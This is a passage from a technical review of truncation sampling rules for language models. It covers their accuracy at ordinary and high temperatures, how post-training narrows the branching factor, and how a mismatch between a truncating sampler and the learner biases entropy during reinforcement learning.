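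The different texts mostly ended in the same answers. Accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage points within each of the eight pairs of settings for which it was measured. Three of the pairs compared settings of different rules, and five compared two settings of the same rule.

By their estimate, detecting a difference as small as one point would take about 15,000 to 24,000 problems, with each rule answering each problem once. GSM8K has 1,319. Running the rules together, as above, removes much of the noise, but a study would still need about 8 samples per problem on GSM8K and 210 on AIME 2025, and on AIME possibly no number would be enough. Most published comparisons between rules fall far short of this, so a reported lead of a point or two is weak evidence in either direction.

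### Ordinary temperatures and high ones

At temperatures of about 1 and below, the newer rules have shown little advantage over a sensible *k* or *p* on tasks with checkable answers. The coding agents in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* did about equally well with every rule at temperature 1. On one set of long writing tasks in the same paper, 90–93% of the texts from each rule stayed coherent and free of loops.

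There are exceptions. On LongBench v2, where models answer questions about texts of up to 120,000 tokens, top-nσ scored 39.5% at temperature 1 and top-p 36.6%. Top-nσ alone gave the right answer 355 times and top-p alone 269 times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In La Rosa's tests, min-p and top-nσ each added about 11 points to Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU-Pro score at temperature 1. But the model's accuracy had already started to fall at that temperature, and the tests didn't include top-p with a *p* below 0.95, which might have done as well. For open-ended text, the best evidence is still the earlier comparison in which readers preferred eta to nucleus sampling, and it used GPT-2 Large.

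At high temperatures, these rules have a large advantage over top-p. La Rosa raised the temperature to 2 on three models and found that top-p delayed the collapse in half of the cases, min-p delayed it further, and top-nσ prevented it. Coding agents based on three Qwen3.5 models fixed no bugs at temperature 2 with top-p, but with top-nσ they fixed between 46% and 62% of a fresh set of 100.

Usually this only recovers what a lower temperature would have achieved on its own. The smallest of the three agents, Qwen3.5-9B, may be an exception. On the original set of bugs, it fixed 51% with top-nσ and 50% with p-less at temperature 2, compared with 33–37% across all the rules at temperature 1. With 100 bugs, the difference is probably not due to chance, but this is a single model and the reason for the gain is unclear.

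## How post-training changes the effect of a cutoff

Most classic experiments on truncation used base models such as GPT-2, but most people now use models that have gone through post-training, in which the model first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning) and then learns from human preferences or from rewards for correct answers. Post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer continuations, which leaves less for a cutoff to remove.

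### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this narrowing with the branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses among at each step. They picture everything a model could write as a tree that branches at every token. If texts of *N* tokens have a total entropy of $H(Y_{1:N})$ in nats, a regular tree with the same uncertainty has $e^{H(Y_{1:N})}$ endpoints, and the number of branches at each step is

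$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N})}{N}\right)$$

The researchers compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news, stories, writing under constraints and prompts made of random characters. They drew 50 samples per prompt and later extended the comparison to OLMo 2 and Qwen models. Post-training typically divided the branching factor by two to five. The effect was largest at the start of an answer, where post-training could lower the branching factor from about 12 to 1.2.

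A branching factor of 1.2 can still include some uncertain steps. For example, nine steps with a single option and a tenth with six equally likely options give a factor of 1.2. Yang and colleagues sampled with a nucleus at *p* = 0.9 and computed entropy after the cut, so their branching factor describes the choices that remain after truncation, not how much probability the cutoff removed.

The branching factor usually fell as a text went on, in both base and post-trained models. It fell even when the prompt was random characters. When the researchers replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again.

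This seems to conflict with the finding by Cao and colleagues that entropy rises with length in base models. The cutoff may explain much of the difference. They sampled from the full distribution, where a low-probability token can derail the text, while a nucleus at 0.9 removes most such tokens. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish that the cutoff is the cause.

### How much the settings still matter

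If few tokens are plausible, changing the cutoff should have little effect. Yang and colleagues tested this on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model | *T* = 0.6, *p* = 0.9 | *T* = 0.6, no cutoff | *T* = 1, *p* = 0.9 | *T* = 1, no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
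| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 59.7% |

The paper contrasts relative losses of under 10% in post-trained models with up to 31% in base models. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 20% of its accuracy between the first column and the last, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter base model, so size appears to matter as well as post-training.

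Those losses result from both a higher temperature and the removal of the cutoff. The last two columns isolate the effect of the cutoff at temperature 1. Removing it lowered scores by 8.5 and 10 points for the base models, 7 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 3 points for the DeepSeek model and 1.6 points for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. At temperature 0.6, removing it lowered scores by at most 4 points. The paper gives each score a margin of 2 to 5 points, so the smaller differences could be noise. The loss for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more credible because La Rosa also found that cutoffs helped this model at temperature 1.

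The branching factor is only a rough guide to these losses. At temperature 0.6, it was 1.31 for both the large base model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which fits their similar losses. It was lower for the DeepSeek model (1.23) than for Llama-3-70B-Instruct (1.28), even though the DeepSeek model lost three times as large a share of its accuracy.

### Where the narrowing comes from

The stage of post-training that causes most of the narrowing differs between models. For story writing with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, imitating example answers lowered the branching factor by 42%, and the next stage, training on preferences, lowered it by 21%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, imitation lowered it by 15% and preference training by 26%. In another set of models, imitation lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and two methods of preference training each lowered it further, to 2.17.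 A third method, which repeatedly collected preferences on the model's latest answers, lowered it less.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards openings that already lead to predictable text. To test this, they had the base Llama-3-70B write answers, with a small post-trained model supplying one word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. The branching factor fell quickly, and most of the supplied words came early in the answer. The result suggests that a base model can already write in a narrow, answer-like style once it has a suitable opening. It doesn't show that post-training works only this way, since a model can also learn which steps to take from rewards for correct answers.

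### When entropy falls too far

A cutoff is easiest to justify for a model whose own text is less predictable than human text. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning removes some or all of that excess unpredictability. It lowered entropy but also raised log loss on human text, so the tuned models gave less probability to what people wrote.

In the largest tuned models, entropy fell below log loss. Further truncation would widen that gap, because removing the least probable tokens and renormalising can't raise the entropy at a decoding step.

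Within the Qwen2.5 family, entropy fell more and log loss rose more in larger models, but this pattern didn't hold across families. A chat assistant isn't trained mainly to continue the human-written articles, stories and code in these tests, so a higher log loss on them doesn't necessarily mean it's a worse assistant. The higher log loss matters more to someone who wants the model to write in the range of styles that people do.

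### The settings that developers recommend

The recommended settings for Qwen3's thinking mode, a temperature of 0.6, *k* of 20 and *p* of 0.95, remove more tokens than the same *p* would alone. Luo and Chen describe a sampler that applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a probability of just over 85%, a temperature of 0.6 raises that probability to 95%, so top-p keeps only that token. These settings would leave 1 token in PEAKED, 1 in MIDDLING and 19 in FLAT, the three invented distributions.

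Even without the lower temperature, nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95 often leaves a reasoning model only one token to sample. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) found that the top token of a 9-billion-parameter model had a probability above 0.95 at 60% of the steps in its solutions to mathematics problems. At those steps, any lower *p* would also keep only the top token.

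Users of open models can change these settings, whereas several frontier models fix the temperature, as Aboulalaâ noted.

Published recommendations for sampling settings usually describe how to run or evaluate a finished model, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading them as the settings used in training. Recommended settings can still end up being used in training, however. Wang and colleagues infer from the code of Megatron-LM's reinforcement-learning tool that it leaves top-k unset, so the software generating the text takes the value from the model's configuration file. For Qwen3, that value is 20.

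### Why truncation can bias reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program scores them. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable. The difference between an answer's score and the average is its advantage.

Usually one program, the generator, produces the answers, and another, the learner, computes their probabilities and updates the model. If only the generator applies a cutoff, the learner treats samples from the truncated distribution as if they came from the full one.

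Suppose that every sampled token receives the same advantage *c*. Nothing distinguishes good tokens from bad ones, so the updates should cancel out on average. They do cancel if the samples come from the full distribution *p*. If they come from a truncated distribution *q*, the expected change in a token's logit is

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,c\,\bigl(q(v) - p(v)\bigr)$$

where η is the size of the training step. For the four tokens that can follow "So long and thanks for", top-k sampling with *k* = 2 gives these differences.

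| Token | Full probability, *p* | Sampled probability, *q* | *q* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.57 | +0.13 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.43 | +0.10 |
| your | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| that | 0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |

A positive *c* raises the logits of the two tokens that survived the cut and lowers the others, which sharpens the distribution. A negative *c* does the opposite, moving probability into the tail even though no sampled answer contained tail tokens. Wang and colleagues proved that the direction of the effect is the same for any rule that keeps the most probable tokens. To a first approximation, a positive *c* lowers entropy and a negative one raises it.

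Advantages normally sum to zero over the answers to a problem, but training often weights each answer by its length. If a correct answer has 500 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, and a wrong one has 1,500 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, the average over all 2,000 tokens is −0.25. Long answers are wrong more often, especially when the program counts answers that reach the length limit as wrong, so this average is often negative and entropy rises.

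### What happened in training

Wang and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on mathematics problems, sampling with *k* = 20 and *p* = 0.95 at temperature 1 while the learner used the full distribution. With this mismatch, and with over-length answers counted as failures, accuracy on unseen problems fell from 46% at the start to 28% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. When the learner renormalised over the candidate pool, as the sampler did, accuracy reached 69% after 100 steps.

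Leaving over-length answers out of the update while still counting them in the average made the net push positive, and entropy fell. In shorter runs, the difference between the two treatments almost disappeared when the researchers either sampled without a cutoff or corrected the learner. Correcting the learner had this effect even though the samples were still truncated, which shows that truncation itself didn't cause the difference.

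The choice between top-k and top-p also affected how high entropy rose. As a distribution flattens, a fixed *k* discards more and more probability, which strengthens the push, while top-p never discards more than 1 − *p*. In runs that set the net push to zero but left a smaller bias from differences between answers, entropy peaked at 4.5 to 7.3 nats with top-k and top-p together. With top-p alone, it peaked at 1.4 to 1.7 nats and then fell.

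A larger model, with 9 billion parameters, also did worse without the correction. Ten uncorrected training steps lowered its accuracy from 79% to 75%, while training with a corrected learner raised it to 84%. However, the starting model had already gone through 20 uncorrected steps, so part of the gain may have been recovery from those steps. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct changed in the same direction, but its entropy responded only about an eighth as strongly as that of the small Qwen model.

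### Replaying the cut or disabling it

Importance ratios are the standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution. They multiply each update by $p(v)/q(v)$, the token's probability under the learner divided by its probability under the sampler. They hardly correct for truncation, because every token in the pool has the same ratio, *m*, which is the pool's total probability before renormalisation. In the experiments, *m* averaged 0.99, and importance ratios left 98% of the effect in place.

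Ratios can correct a difference in temperature because every token can still be drawn. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) uses capped ratios to train with a temperature that starts high and falls as an answer gets longer.

When the sampler truncates, one remedy is to record which tokens were in the pool at each step and have the learner renormalise its own probabilities over the same pool. Both then use the same distribution, so a constant advantage has no average effect. Wang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3.2, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Cognition's SWE-1.7 as systems that do this. The learner can also recompute the pool, but small numerical differences between the sampler and the learner left the sampled token outside the recomputed pool about 0.06% of the time.

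*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an earlier method, NLPO, which applies a cutoff to the model during training. NLPO takes a top-p pool from a periodically updated copy of the model and gives all other tokens zero probability.

The simpler remedy is to turn truncation off. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this because its analysis requires that the sampler can draw any token to which the learner gives nonzero probability. But full sampling lets tail tokens into the training answers, where rewards can reinforce them, as with the gibberish in ZAYA1-8B.

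Most recipes that disclose their sampling settings avoid the mismatch by not truncating. Wang and colleagues surveyed 105 reports and recipes, not counting some they had sought out because the software truncates by default. Of the 55 that disclosed how they sampled, 46 used no cutoff and matched the temperature, 2 corrected for truncation, 5 truncated without a correction, and 2 had an uncorrected difference in temperature. Most reports on large models were among the 50 that didn't disclose their settings, so the survey is weak evidence of how leading companies train.

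### An adaptive cutoff during training

A cutoff could still be useful in training if it kept bad tokens out of long answers. Dia (2026), in *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, tested this with a method called ANTS. It starts from top-nσ but makes *n*, the width of the cut in standard deviations, proportional to the entropy *H* of the distribution:

$$n = \gamma H$$

For each answer, a controller chooses γ from ten values between 5 and 32, or chooses no truncation. The rule is strict mainly where the model is already confident. At γ = 5 and with a typical standard deviation of 1.9, a step with an entropy of 0.1 nats keeps only tokens at least 39% as probable as the top one. At an entropy of 1 nat, the threshold falls to about 1/13,000 of the top token's probability, unless a cap on *n* applies.

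Dia applied ANTS while training a reasoning model with 33 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active for any token. The comparison model used no truncation. The table shows the difference between the two models with answer limits of about 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

| Test | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | +4.2 | +2.2 | +3.1 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | +3.7 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
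| GPQA, science | 0.0 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| IFBench, instructions, strict scoring | +1.9 | +7.6 | +10.8 |
| Codeforces, programming, rating points | −59 | +230 | +212 |

Dia reports average gains of 1.9, 3.8 and 5.2 percentage points, excluding the Codeforces ratings. The gains on the paper's eight percentage scores average 1.5, 3.1 and 4.5 points, but the trend is the same. Much of the growth comes from IFBench, which counts twice because it has a strict and a loose score. Without those two scores, the average gain rises from 1.4 points to 2.4.

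The growth is consistent with small risks accumulating in longer answers. At 32K, the model used a third fewer thinking tokens on AIME 2025 while scoring higher, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain. The loss on Codeforces at 8K has no clear explanation. ANTS produced about 40% more solution text there than the comparison model, which is evidence against truncation having cut programs short.

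Because the comparison model used no truncation, the experiment doesn't show that an adaptive cutoff beats a fixed one. A constant *n* or a nucleus at 0.95 might have produced the same gains. The scores are averages over checkpoints during training, so they partly reflect how fast each model improved. ANTS affected both the training samples and the test answers, and the results don't separate the two effects.

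The controller's reward depends on the entropy that each option leaves, not on whether the answers are right. At any single step, not truncating leaves the most entropy, so it is also unclear how the controller would learn when a cutoff helps. The paper doesn't report how often the controller chose each option.

Dia found that training needed the option of no truncation to stay stable. Without that option, training started well, but entropy and several other measures later rose too far. This resembles the drift that Wang and colleagues traced to a mismatch between sampler and learner. The ANTS paper doesn't say whether its learner renormalised over the pool. If the learner didn't, replaying the cut might have prevented the instability.
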